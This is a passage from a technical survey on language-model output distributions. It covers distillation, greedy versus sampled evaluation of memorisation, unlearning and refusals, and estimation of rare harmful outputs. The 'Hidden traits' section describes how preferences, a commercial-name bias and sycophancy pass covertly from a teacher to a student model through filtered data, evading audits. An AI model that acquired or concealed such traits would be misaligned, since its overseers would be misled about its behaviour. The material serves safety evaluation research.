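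The method was tested by distilling Microsoft's Phi-2 into a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 49.1% with ordinary forward KL to 50.3%, and calibration error over the full distribution fell from 1.45 to between 1.19 and 1.42, depending on K. Reverse KL gave about the same accuracy as forward KL but a higher calibration error, at 1.77. On new text, students trained with the new loss also had a lower ordinary KL divergence from the teacher than students trained to minimise that divergence. This is consistent with faster learning, since the runs covered only about two billion tokens. None of these metrics measures how closely the student's ranking of rare tokens matches the teacher's.

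### Distillation towards a higher temperature

Distillation can also flatten a distribution. In *Internalize the Temperature*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) start with a model that reinforcement learning has sharpened so much that its samples provide little signal for further training. They use the same model at a temperature of 1.2 as its teacher, so the target probabilities are flatter but rank the tokens in the same order as the student's.

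In the five-token example, a temperature of 1.2 lowers A's probability from 0.60 to 0.54 and raises E's from 0.010 to 0.018. The first step on forward KL raises D's logit by 0.017η and E's by 0.008η, so the ratio of D to E grows, even though it is smaller in the target. A short run can therefore flatten the top of the distribution without yet giving the tail the shape of a higher temperature. A real network might avoid this by shrinking its context vectors, which would scale all the logits by the same factor.

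The researchers recompute the teacher from the current student at every step, so the target changes as the student does. If the student matched each new target exactly, four rounds would raise the temperature to about 2.1. So they stop early, after 6 steps for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 15 for an eight-billion-parameter one, when average entropy has risen from below 0.08 nats to above 0.12. Entropy quickly grew out of control in models whose outputs were already varied.

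In a smaller Qwen3 model, this training raised entropy at most positions and left the ten most probable tokens almost unchanged. Entropy rose slowly and then jumped, while accuracy remained stable. Around the jump, sampled responses began to diverge from the greedy response earlier, at about the 50th token instead of the 57th. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few previously unlikely openings had become probable enough to be sampled and led to unfamiliar contexts with higher entropy.

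After further reinforcement learning, the eight-billion-parameter model averaged 54.7% pass@8 on five mathematics tests, compared with 51.6% without the flattening and 52.7% when training only used a higher sampling temperature. The evaluations sampled only from the most likely tokens that made up 70% of the probability at each step, so the improvement came from likely tokens.

Reverse KL flattened the model's output distribution about as much as forward KL did. With this teacher, its gradient points in exactly the direction that raises the student's entropy fastest, so the student spreads out its probability instead of concentrating it on a mode. The effect of the loss therefore depends on both the teacher and the direction of the divergence. Forward KL still led to better results after further reinforcement learning, and with reverse KL the larger model's pass@8 fell slightly below the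 baseline, to 50.1%.

### Hidden traits

A teacher's probabilities can also carry information that nobody intended to pass on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported what they called "subliminal learning". They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often, if it had started from the same initial model as the teacher.

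Zur and colleagues proposed token entanglement as the explanation. The output layer cannot move every logit independently, so raising the probability of "owl" may also slightly raise the probabilities of certain numbers. Training a student on those numbers may then raise the probability of "owl". The same sharing of token and context vectors lets a reinforcement-learning update reorder tokens that were never sampled.

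Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives the clearest causal evidence for a related effect. The student learned from a teacher that favoured a particular commercial name, but Madl removed the name's token from the loss. The student's probability for the name still rose to 0.40 on average, around 2,500 times its starting value. The teacher had also shifted probability to tokens with similar output vectors, often related in meaning, and learning to predict those tokens raised the missing token's probability too. If a step pushes two neighbours' logits up by 0.05η each, and each neighbour's output vector has an inner product of 0.6 with the missing token's, the change to the context vector alone raises the missing token's logit by 0.06η.

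To test this account, Madl made the name's output vector orthogonal to its neighbours' vectors. This almost eliminated the leak, whereas random changes of the same size left it intact. Changing the student's temperature, which preserves the order of tokens, could not have produced such a rise. This result is much less mysterious than the one with numbers, because the student learned from words related to the hidden word.

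Output vectors cannot explain every hidden trait. Madl also trained a teacher to agree with users' false claims and excluded explicit words of agreement and correction from the loss. The student still acquired about 63% of the effect, through the network's internal layers rather than neighbouring tokens.

The experiments with numbers are more fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. In one experiment, a Qwen2.5 model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, it named them in 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, the effect vanished.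 It also nearly vanished when they removed the system prompt, the standing instruction that had accompanied every training example. The rank-32 model then named wolves in 12.9% of its answers.

A plausible explanation is that LoRA's restricted correction can reproduce the teacher's numbers only by moving the student towards the teacher as a whole, while full fine-tuning can fit the numbers without changing what the student says about animals. But this is untested in OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because they fine-tuned those models through a service whose methods are not public.

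The trait can pass to the student even without the teacher's unlikely tokens. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats passed best when the teacher always chose its most probable token, which removes the tail from the data, but a preference for eagles passed better at higher temperatures. They suggest the difference depends on how confident the teacher is at the few positions where its trait changes the number it writes. Schrodi and colleagues had already found that leaving such positions out of training stopped the trait from passing to the student.

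The entanglement itself is also difficult to measure. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes at least four things a link between an animal and a number could mean, including that their output vectors are similar and that their probabilities tend to rise together. The association appeared to reverse in two Qwen models, which split numbers into several tokens, but the reversal disappeared once the analysis compared only numbers of the same length.

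## What greedy decoding does not show

Most of the changes described so far affect tokens that greedy decoding never picks, yet many evaluations score only one greedy response per prompt. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024), this is the most common way to evaluate language models, although most applications sample. The text of a greedy response does not show how probable the chosen tokens were, what the alternatives were and how they ranked, or whether another response was more probable.

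### Identical answers from different models

Suppose two models refuse a harmful request under greedy decoding, but when sampled, one gives a harmful reply with a probability of 1% and the other with a probability of one in a billion. A greedy test cannot distinguish them, however often the evaluator repeats it. A hundred samples from the first model contain at least one harmful reply with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, while a hundred from the second almost certainly contain none. A hundred harmless samples are still weak evidence of safety, because the first model produces them 37% of the time. Detecting at least one harmful reply from the first model with 95% probability takes 299 samples.

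Some of the missing information takes almost no effort to collect. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can record them for the chosen token and the most likely alternatives at each step. This would show whether greedy decoding chose a token with probability 0.999 or one with probability 0.34 over another at 0.33. But these probabilities cover only alternatives one token away from the greedy text. To find out where an alternative leads, the evaluator has to insert it and let the model continue.

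A greedy response can be improbable as a whole even when each of its tokens is very likely. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a 500-token response has a probability of only about 0.7%, though many of the other possible responses may mean much the same thing.

### The greedy response and the most probable response

A greedy response need not be the modal response, as the earlier two-token example showed. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that greedy decoding always finds the modal response if that response has a probability above one half. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. None of these exceeds one, so each is at least as large as the product. If the product is above one half, every token's conditional probability is too, which makes each token the most likely one at its step.

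The condition is hard to meet for long text. A hundred-token response meets it only if its tokens have an average probability above 0.993. If no response has a probability above one half, greedy decoding is not guaranteed to find the most likely one. Finding it is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known algorithm can always do it efficiently. Computing the probability of a given response is easier.

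Huang and colleagues used this difference to look for more probable responses. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, kept the one with the highest probability under the model, and compared its accuracy with that of the greedy response. They tested seven models on six tasks, with up to 256 questions per task. Accuracy rose in 24 of the 42 combinations and fell in the other 18.

The table shows results for four of the models on MATH, with percentages calculated from the relative changes the paper reports. Majority voting takes the final answer that appears most often among the 50 samples.

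| Model | Greedy | Most probable of 50 | Majority of 50 | At least one of 50 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.0 | 29.0 | 39.6 | 81.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 67.6 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.2 | 54.1 | 68.4 | 93.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 75.7 | 96.0 |

For the three remaining models, all from the Phi-3 family, the most probable of 50 samples scored within two points of the greedy response. The largest relative gain in the study, 127% for the Llama model on college physics, is weak evidence about likelihood. That model's greedy accuracy was only 14.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so greedy decoding probably failed for another reason, such as the format of the answer.

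Choosing the most probable sample can also backfire. Huang and colleagues found that it sometimes selected short answers that showed too little working. Mittal and colleagues saw the same weakness when they trained models for likelihood.

Majority voting beat greedy decoding in 40 of the 42 combinations. It estimates the total probability of each final answer across all the responses that reach it. An answer reached by many different responses may have the largest total even if each response is improbable. Greedy decoding produces only one response, which need not end in the model's most probable answer.

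A further experiment indicates that a greedy response can be far less probable than the mode. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on its own most probable samples, then measured the probability of the new model's responses under the original model. On MATH, the average log-probability of these responses was 48 nats higher than that of the original model's greedy responses, a factor of about 10²¹ in probability. On the easier GSM8K problems, the difference was only 1.5 nats. Shorter responses may account for some of the gap on MATH, but the original model still assigned much more probability to some responses that greedy decoding missed.

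### Other first tokens

In 2024, Wang and Zhou took the most probable first tokens for a question and had the model continue greedily from each one. Pretrained models often gave a direct, wrong answer when they began with the top token. Some of the other first tokens led to step-by-step working, although the prompt hadn't asked for it. The models also tended to be more confident in the final answers they reached through step-by-step working, and Wang and Zhou used that confidence to choose between the responses.

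The finding changed how to interpret a poor greedy score. A pretrained model could fail a question under greedy decoding because it ranked a bad opening first, even though an opening ranked one or two places lower led to sound reasoning. Huang and colleagues later described the method as a form of sharpening.

Later work on reinforcement learning suggests that training can make such openings more likely. Forcing a base model to begin with "Alright", the GRPO model's usual first word, recovered part of GRPO's accuracy gain on AIME. Meng and colleagues' base and trained models also differed most near the start of a response. Once training has made a useful opening the most likely one, greedy decoding reveals an ability that previously required a lower-ranked token. Comparing greedy scores before and after training can therefore overstate how much the model has learned.

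### Memorised text

When the output of interest is a known passage, nobody needs to sample at all. An evaluator can feed the passage to the model and multiply the probabilities of its successive tokens. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, apply this to text that models have memorised from their training data. The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training example and checks whether the greedy continuation matches the next 50 exactly. Hayes and colleagues instead compute the probability p_z that sampling produces those 50 tokens. The number of samples n required to produce them at least once with probability p then satisfies

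n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

This takes one query per example, as the greedy test does.

A single token can hide a memorised passage from greedy decoding. In one example, the greedy continuation of a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters matched the training text for 36 tokens. The next token in the text ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and diverged from the text. Yet every later token of the training text ranked first, given the training text before it. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step reproduced the whole passage with probability 16.2%, or about once in six attempts. The passage was also more probable than the greedy continuation.

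Greedy decoding can also overstate how easily a passage can be extracted. If each of a passage's 50 tokens ranks first with a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the passage on the first attempt, but sampling produces it only about once in 190 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%). The greedy test would class this passage as extractable and the previous one as safe, although sampling is over thirty times as likely to produce the previous one.

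Hayes and colleagues ran both tests on 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, which were part of the models' training data. The greedy test extracted 1.3% of them from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07% from one with 12 billion. With unlimited attempts, sampling could extract at most 9.04% from the smaller model and 16.07% from the larger one.

These maximums probably overstate memorisation, because with unlimited attempts a model will eventually produce even text that was not in its training data. To check, Hayes and colleagues ran the smaller model on emails it had not been trained on. With 500,000 attempts per example and a required probability of 0.9, they could extract 4.4% of the Enron examples but only 0.3% of the emails outside the training data. This suggests that sampling extracts roughly three times as much memorised text as greedy decoding, rather than seven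 times. The control is imperfect, since the emails outside the training data came from a spam collection and may have been harder to predict than office emails.

The greedy rate overstates how much someone can extract by sampling only a few times. With the smaller model, sampling needed more than 17 attempts per example to match the greedy rate at a required probability of 0.5, and more than 169 at 0.999. Greedy rates can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling at every number of attempts and required probability.

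### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, giving the model 50 tokens and computing the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters in such passages, and it depends on the threshold. The table gives coverage of the first Harry Potter novel.

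| Model | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always reproduces a passage whose probability is above one half. It may or may not reproduce other passages. Lowering the probability threshold from 50% to 1% roughly doubles the coverage for Llama 3.1 70B and multiplies it by nearly six for Llama 1 65B. A test that finds only high-probability passages would therefore miss a larger share of what the older model has memorised.

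Cooper and colleagues' controls support using a probability of 0.1% as the threshold for memorisation. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published after the model's training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. Memorised text was therefore many orders of magnitude more probable than text the model had not memorised, a difference that a test cannot measure if it only checks for an exact greedy match.

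Cooper and colleagues also recovered almost the entire novel from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with the book's first few words. They used beam search, a deterministic method that keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step instead of one. Their program generated 50 tokens at a time from up to 3,000 tokens of context and added a chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped at the end of a chapter. The result had a word-level similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. This is an extreme case, and the model memorised little of most of the other books.

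Cooper and colleagues report that beam search can also reproduce some passages in one attempt when their sampling probability is only about 0.1%, or about one in a thousand attempts. A passage with a low sampling probability therefore isn't necessarily hard to obtain, because someone who controls the decoder can search for it.

These measurements come almost entirely from models that had not been trained as assistants, so they don't show how reinforcement learning or distillation affects memorised text. The method would suit that question well because it gives the probability of a fixed passage. Researchers could compute that probability before and after training to see which rare passages had become rarer and which had overtaken others.

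### Unlearning and refusals

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular information from a model while keeping its other abilities. It can be tested by asking the model about the removed material and checking its greedy answer. Scholten and colleagues ran this test on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted a response as a leak if it contained the keyword that answers the question. The information seemed to be gone under greedy decoding, but sampling still produced correct answers.

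Scholten and colleagues report upper confidence bounds on the probability of these leaks, and the bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions. An upper bound is higher than the observed rate by construction. If they used 1,024 samples per question, as in other tests, a bound of 10% would correspond to an observed rate of about 8%, so the leaks would still be frequent.

They also tested several unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark in which models must forget invented authors, and scored each response by its overlap with the true answer. For one question, they drew 1,024 responses from each of several models. Some pairs of methods had identical greedy scores but very different distributions of sampled scores. One model might almost always reveal the same small part of the answer, while another usually reveals less but occasionally gives the full answer.

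For two of the methods, which both raise the model's loss on the text to be forgotten, the greedy score did match the average sampled score across the benchmark, but the sampled scores still varied considerably. For a secret such as a password, the average matters less than the chance that a single response contains the whole secret.

To reduce leaks, Scholten and colleagues add a term to the unlearning loss that lowers entropy on questions about the forgotten material and slightly raises it on other questions. They also switch to greedy decoding when the model's average confidence exceeds a threshold. In their experiments, these two changes nearly eliminated variation in the answers about the forgotten material and had little effect on the model's usefulness elsewhere.

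But lowering entropy sharpens the output distribution, which can make information harder to sample without removing it. If the new loss only shrank the tail, the correct answer would keep its rank among the alternatives, and someone with access to the weights could try to recover it by raising the temperature or searching for it directly. Scholten and colleagues measured leakage under ordinary sampling and did not test for this kind of recovery. The approach also depends on the greedy response being harmless, because it makes that response more common.

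Refusals show a similar gap. On 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, Scholten and colleagues found that three models with up to seven billion parameters generally looked safe under greedy decoding, but not when judged by upper bounds from sampling. Comparing a greedy result with an upper bound somewhat exaggerates the difference, but they also drew 1,024 responses to a single request from each model, and the average toxicity was higher than that of the greedy response for all three models.

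When the greedy response is completely harmless, sampled responses can only be equally harmless or worse. A model whose greedy response is harmful may still refuse in most samples. Greedy decoding therefore reduces the probability of a harmful response to a yes or a no, which can understate or overstate that probability.

Sampling can also miss rare leaks. If none of 1,024 responses contains one, the 95% upper bound on the probability that a response leaks is still about 0.3%. For scores that vary continuously, Scholten and colleagues use a more general bound, which adds a margin of about four percentage points at the same confidence and sample size. It therefore cannot show that an outcome's probability is below about 4%. Estimating the probability of one-in-a-million leaks requires other methods.

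### Why training widens the blind spot

Training can completely change the tail without changing any greedy response. In the five-token example, suppose token E begins a harmful reply. The table compares the original model with one in which training shrank the tail, as a temperature of 0.5 would, and one in which training swapped the probabilities of D and E.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | Chance of E in 100 samples |
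|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 63% |
| Tail cut | 0.829 | 0.144 | 0.023 | 0.0037 | 0.00023 | 2% |
| Tail rearranged | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 98% |

Greedy decoding picks A in all three rows. The first and last rows also have exactly the same entropy, so an evaluator who recorded the entropy and the top token's probability would find no change between them.

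In real training runs, the top choice can stay the same while the rest of the distribution changes. Chen and colleagues' recommendation model usually kept its first choice through reinforcement learning, but most of the correct products that had ranked between 11th and 500th fell. In Meng and colleagues' comparison of language models, the top token stayed the same at about 30% of the positions where the distribution had clearly changed. A greedy test would not directly detect any of these changes.

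Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a small change. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.43 and token B has 0.42, and training reverses them. Each probability changes by only one percentage point, and a user who samples would hardly notice. But the greedy response now contains B, and everything after it may be different. Two nearly identical models can therefore produce greedy responses that have little in common after the first few words. Running both models on the same text, as Meng and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

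Sharpening makes it easier to overlook what greedy decoding misses. If training raises the average probability of the chosen tokens from 0.99 to 0.999, the probability of a 500-token greedy response rises from 0.7% to 61%. Most users then see the greedy response, and an evaluator who compares it with a handful of samples will usually find that they agree. That agreement confirms what the typical response is, but it doesn't show how training has distributed probability among the rare ones.

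Judging a model by its greedy responses probably makes the problem worse, because developers will keep training until those responses look right, which removes only the faults that appear in them. Unlearning is the clearest case. Existing methods typically concentrate on the greedy output, according to Scholten and colleagues, and evaluators then use the same output to judge whether the methods worked.

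### What greedy evaluation is good for

Greedy evaluation takes much less compute than sampling because it needs only one response per prompt, whereas Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024. On a benchmark with thousands of long problems, a developer may be able to test every checkpoint with greedy decoding but only the final model with sampling. Greedy decoding also removes sampling noise from comparisons between models, though not the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions.

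Greedy decoding also makes faults easier to reproduce, because the same model, prompt and software should nearly always give the same response. Exceptions can occur when the top tokens are nearly tied, since numerical noise can reverse their order and the rest of the response can then change. Sharpening should make such ties less common, at least where it raises the top token's probability well above any other token's.

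A greedy score is sometimes also a good estimate of average accuracy. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three models, two of them instruction-tuned, 240 short arithmetic problems and asked for only the final number.

| Model | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, instruction-tuned | 30.4% | 30.4% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 11.7% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
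| OLMoE-7B, base model | 5.8% | 4.9% | 3.8% |

For the tuned models, greedy decoding and sampling gave almost the same accuracy. Grover attributes this to instruction tuning, which is plausible because tuning tends to concentrate the distribution. But the evidence is thin, because the base model also differs from the others in size and design, and its accuracy fell by only about five problems out of 240. An unlikely token has few chances to derail a short numerical answer, so the results might differ for longer reasoning. Grover ran greedy decoding only once per problem, assuming that it would always give the same result, so the study doesn't test repeatability.

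The best reason to evaluate a model with greedy decoding is that the product uses greedy decoding. If a company uses a model to sort support tickets at a temperature of zero, its customers will receive the greedy response, and an alternative token with a 1% probability at a given step will almost never appear for that prompt. But a token that ranks second after one wording may rank first after another, so a tester should try many variations of the prompt instead of drawing many samples from one.

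Greedy evaluation shows what a greedily decoded product will return for particular prompts and whether an update has changed it. It can also show that a model can produce a certain answer or memorised passage, because one success is enough. For a sharply peaked model with short answers, it can give a rough estimate of average accuracy. A failure under greedy decoding doesn't show that the model lacks an ability, and a clean response doesn't show that unlearning has removed a fact or that a harmful reply is rare. Testing these claims requires the probability of a known text or many samples. Deciding whether training has shrunk the tail or rearranged it requires comparing both models' probabilities for the same unlikely outputs.

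## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Comparing two models' tails requires the probability of the same rare output under each model. Estimating these probabilities by drawing many samples and counting soon takes too much compute.

### The limit of plain sampling

If an output has probability p, the chance that n samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−pn) when p is small. This equals 5% when pn is about 3. So if n samples contain no instance, the 95% upper bound on the probability is about 3/n. Ruling out a probability of one in a million takes about three million samples with no instances.

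Measuring a rare probability takes many more samples than bounding it. If an output has probability p, the relative standard error from n samples is about 1/√(pn), so an error of 10% requires seeing the output about 100 times. That takes about 100 million samples for a one-in-a-million output and about 10¹¹ for a one-in-a-billion output, a figure that Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Comparing models also takes many samples. If training halves a probability of one in a million, a tester needs nearly 50 million samples from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level.

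Sampling a model thousands of times can reveal harmful outputs that greedy decoding misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, sampled 10,000 responses to each request, and had another model judge them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy response to 1.6% of the requests, but at least one harmful sampled response to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

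With so many samples, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. For Olmo, however, the judge flagged nothing for 82% of requests. If false alarms are equally likely for every request and model, their rate is therefore at most about one in 50,000, and they can account for flagged responses to at most 18% of requests for any model. An estimate far below one in 50,000 may still reflect only the judge's errors.

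### Scoring a known string

The tester can compute the exact probability of a known piece of text without sampling, as in the tests for memorised passages. This works equally well for probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻³⁰.

The probability of a single string is only a lower bound on the probability of a behaviour, because most behaviours can be worded in many ways. If a behaviour has 10,000 wordings, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, its probability is 10⁻⁵. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) scored fixed sentences containing dangerous instructions, and point out that the score misses the same instructions in a different word order.

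Comparing the score before and after training can also be misleading. If a trained model starts most answers with "Alright", a sentence that starts differently becomes much less probable, even if the model reveals the same information as often as before. Jones and colleagues also scored a single revealing keyword, given the words before it in the target sentence. The keyword score depends less on the opening, but it measures the risk only when someone has already written the start of the response for the model.

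### Importance sampling

Importance sampling covers all the wordings of a behaviour at once. The tester draws responses from a second distribution q, called the proposal, under which the rare event is more common. Each response that contains the event counts as p(y)/q(y) instead of 1, where p is the original model's probability:

P(event) = average of 1[y contains the event] × p(y) / q(y), for y drawn from q

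The expected value is correct because sampling multiplies each term by q(y), which cancels the q(y) in the denominator. The proposal must give some probability to every response that contains the event.

Suppose the event has a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the model and 0.1 under a proposal distribution that raises the probability of every instance by the same factor. Each instance then has a weight of 10⁻⁵. A thousand samples from the proposal contain about 100 instances, so the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a relative standard error of about 9.5%. Plain sampling would need about 110 million samples for the same precision.

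The method can also fail without visible signs. Suppose the proposal favours responses that hold only 1% of the event's probability and almost never produces the other 99%. A thousand samples will contain many instances of the event with steady weights, yet the estimate will be about 100 times too low. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because a very rare run would include a neglected response with an enormous weight. Yang and colleagues stress that steady weights among the observed instances do not show that the proposal covers the unobserved ones.

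#### Rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with other methods on a related problem. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. They decoded greedily, so the randomness came only from the input. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, using target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually not find a target.

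The first importance-sampling method treats each position in the input separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's logit, then samples tokens with higher estimates more often. The second method uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to take a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those that give the target a high logit. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that raise the logit only when they appear together.

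Two other methods work without finding an input that produces the target output. One fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then extrapolates to the point where the target's logit is the highest. The other splits the network's final activation for each sample into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

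Both importance-sampling methods beat recombination, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve did barely better than giving the same estimate for every target. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the position-by-position one did better on smaller models and the random walk on larger ones.

Wu and Hilton's comparison depends on the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice. Many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeats the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero. In that comparison, the importance-sampling methods often return zero for the rarest targets, while recombination tends to overestimate their probabilities.

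The same paper proposes a form of multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give a combined probability of 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on two of the three models and tied with recombination on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did best because it tended to err towards overestimates. The reference values for the rarest targets are also uncertain, because Wu and Hilton obtained them from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times.

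#### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to a particular request. They built the proposal distribution with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations during generation. The vector is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless examples. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they blended the steered and original models' probabilities, then sampled from the original alone after the first part of the response.

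The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. Much smaller estimates are harder to trust. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², but the 10,000 plain samples used as a check were too few to distinguish that from 10⁻⁶.

The probability of a harmful response also depended heavily on the wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but plain sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful responses quickly. Comparing two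 checkpoints on one wording could therefore easily give a different result from comparing them on another.

Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model as the proposal distribution. The training rewards a smooth substitute for the event, such as the probability of a token that the event requires, and penalises the copy's reverse KL divergence from the original. A feedback rule strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹.

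For the simplest events, which depend on whether particular tokens are present, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at probabilities below 10⁻⁷, even counting training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the error at the 95th percentile still averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. At that precision, a researcher could establish that training had made an output a thousand times rarer, but not that it had halved the output's probability. Harmful plans also have no obvious smooth substitute, and in preliminary tests the error grew as the substitute matched the event less closely.

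*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) takes another approach, changing responses step by step with a Markov chain. Yang and colleagues report that the method found no instances of events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵ in their tests.

### Extrapolating to deployment scale

Importance sampling deliberately makes a model fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) argues that this may be dangerous when the failures are severe, for example if an agent can act on real systems. The paper uses extrapolation instead.

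Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful output, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set of prompts. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Under extreme-value theory, the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten highest scores.

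Suppose that, among 1,000 prompts, the tenth most dangerous has a harmful-output probability of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous has 10⁻⁴. A line through these two points multiplies the exponent by two-thirds for each tenfold increase in prompts. The most dangerous of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1.7%.

The tests compared forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000, mainly using the probabilities that two Claude models and their base models gave to fixed sentences about 19 dangerous substances. Forecasts of the highest probability for any prompt in the larger set were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting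 from 900 prompts to 90,000.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. If the average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method erred more often on the safe side and underestimated the risk in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled responses and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in them, which avoids most of the problem with wording. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these probabilities were large enough to measure with 100 to 500 samples per prompt. All the forecasts assume that future users will write the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Extrapolation can estimate how the worst case grows with use but cannot show whether training reordered the responses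 to any one prompt.

### Guaranteed bounds

A deterministic search can give bounds that do not depend on chance. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) searches the tree of possible responses, starting with an empty response of probability 1. At each step, the program takes the most probable unfinished response and computes the probability of every possible next token. A fixed test classifies each complete response as acceptable or not.

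The total probability of the unacceptable responses found so far is a lower bound on the probability of failure. Adding the probability of everything not yet classified gives an upper bound. If the search has classified 70% of the probability as acceptable and 2% as unacceptable, the probability of failure lies between 2% and 30%. The bounds are valid no matter when the search stops.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks with 300 prompts each. On the toxicity task, the search established a failure probability above 10% for 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based method did, and ran the model about a quarter as often. For Qwen3-4B, the search put the probability of a non-toxic response between average bounds of 68.4% and 90.8%, while sampling put it between 65.4% and 99.7%.

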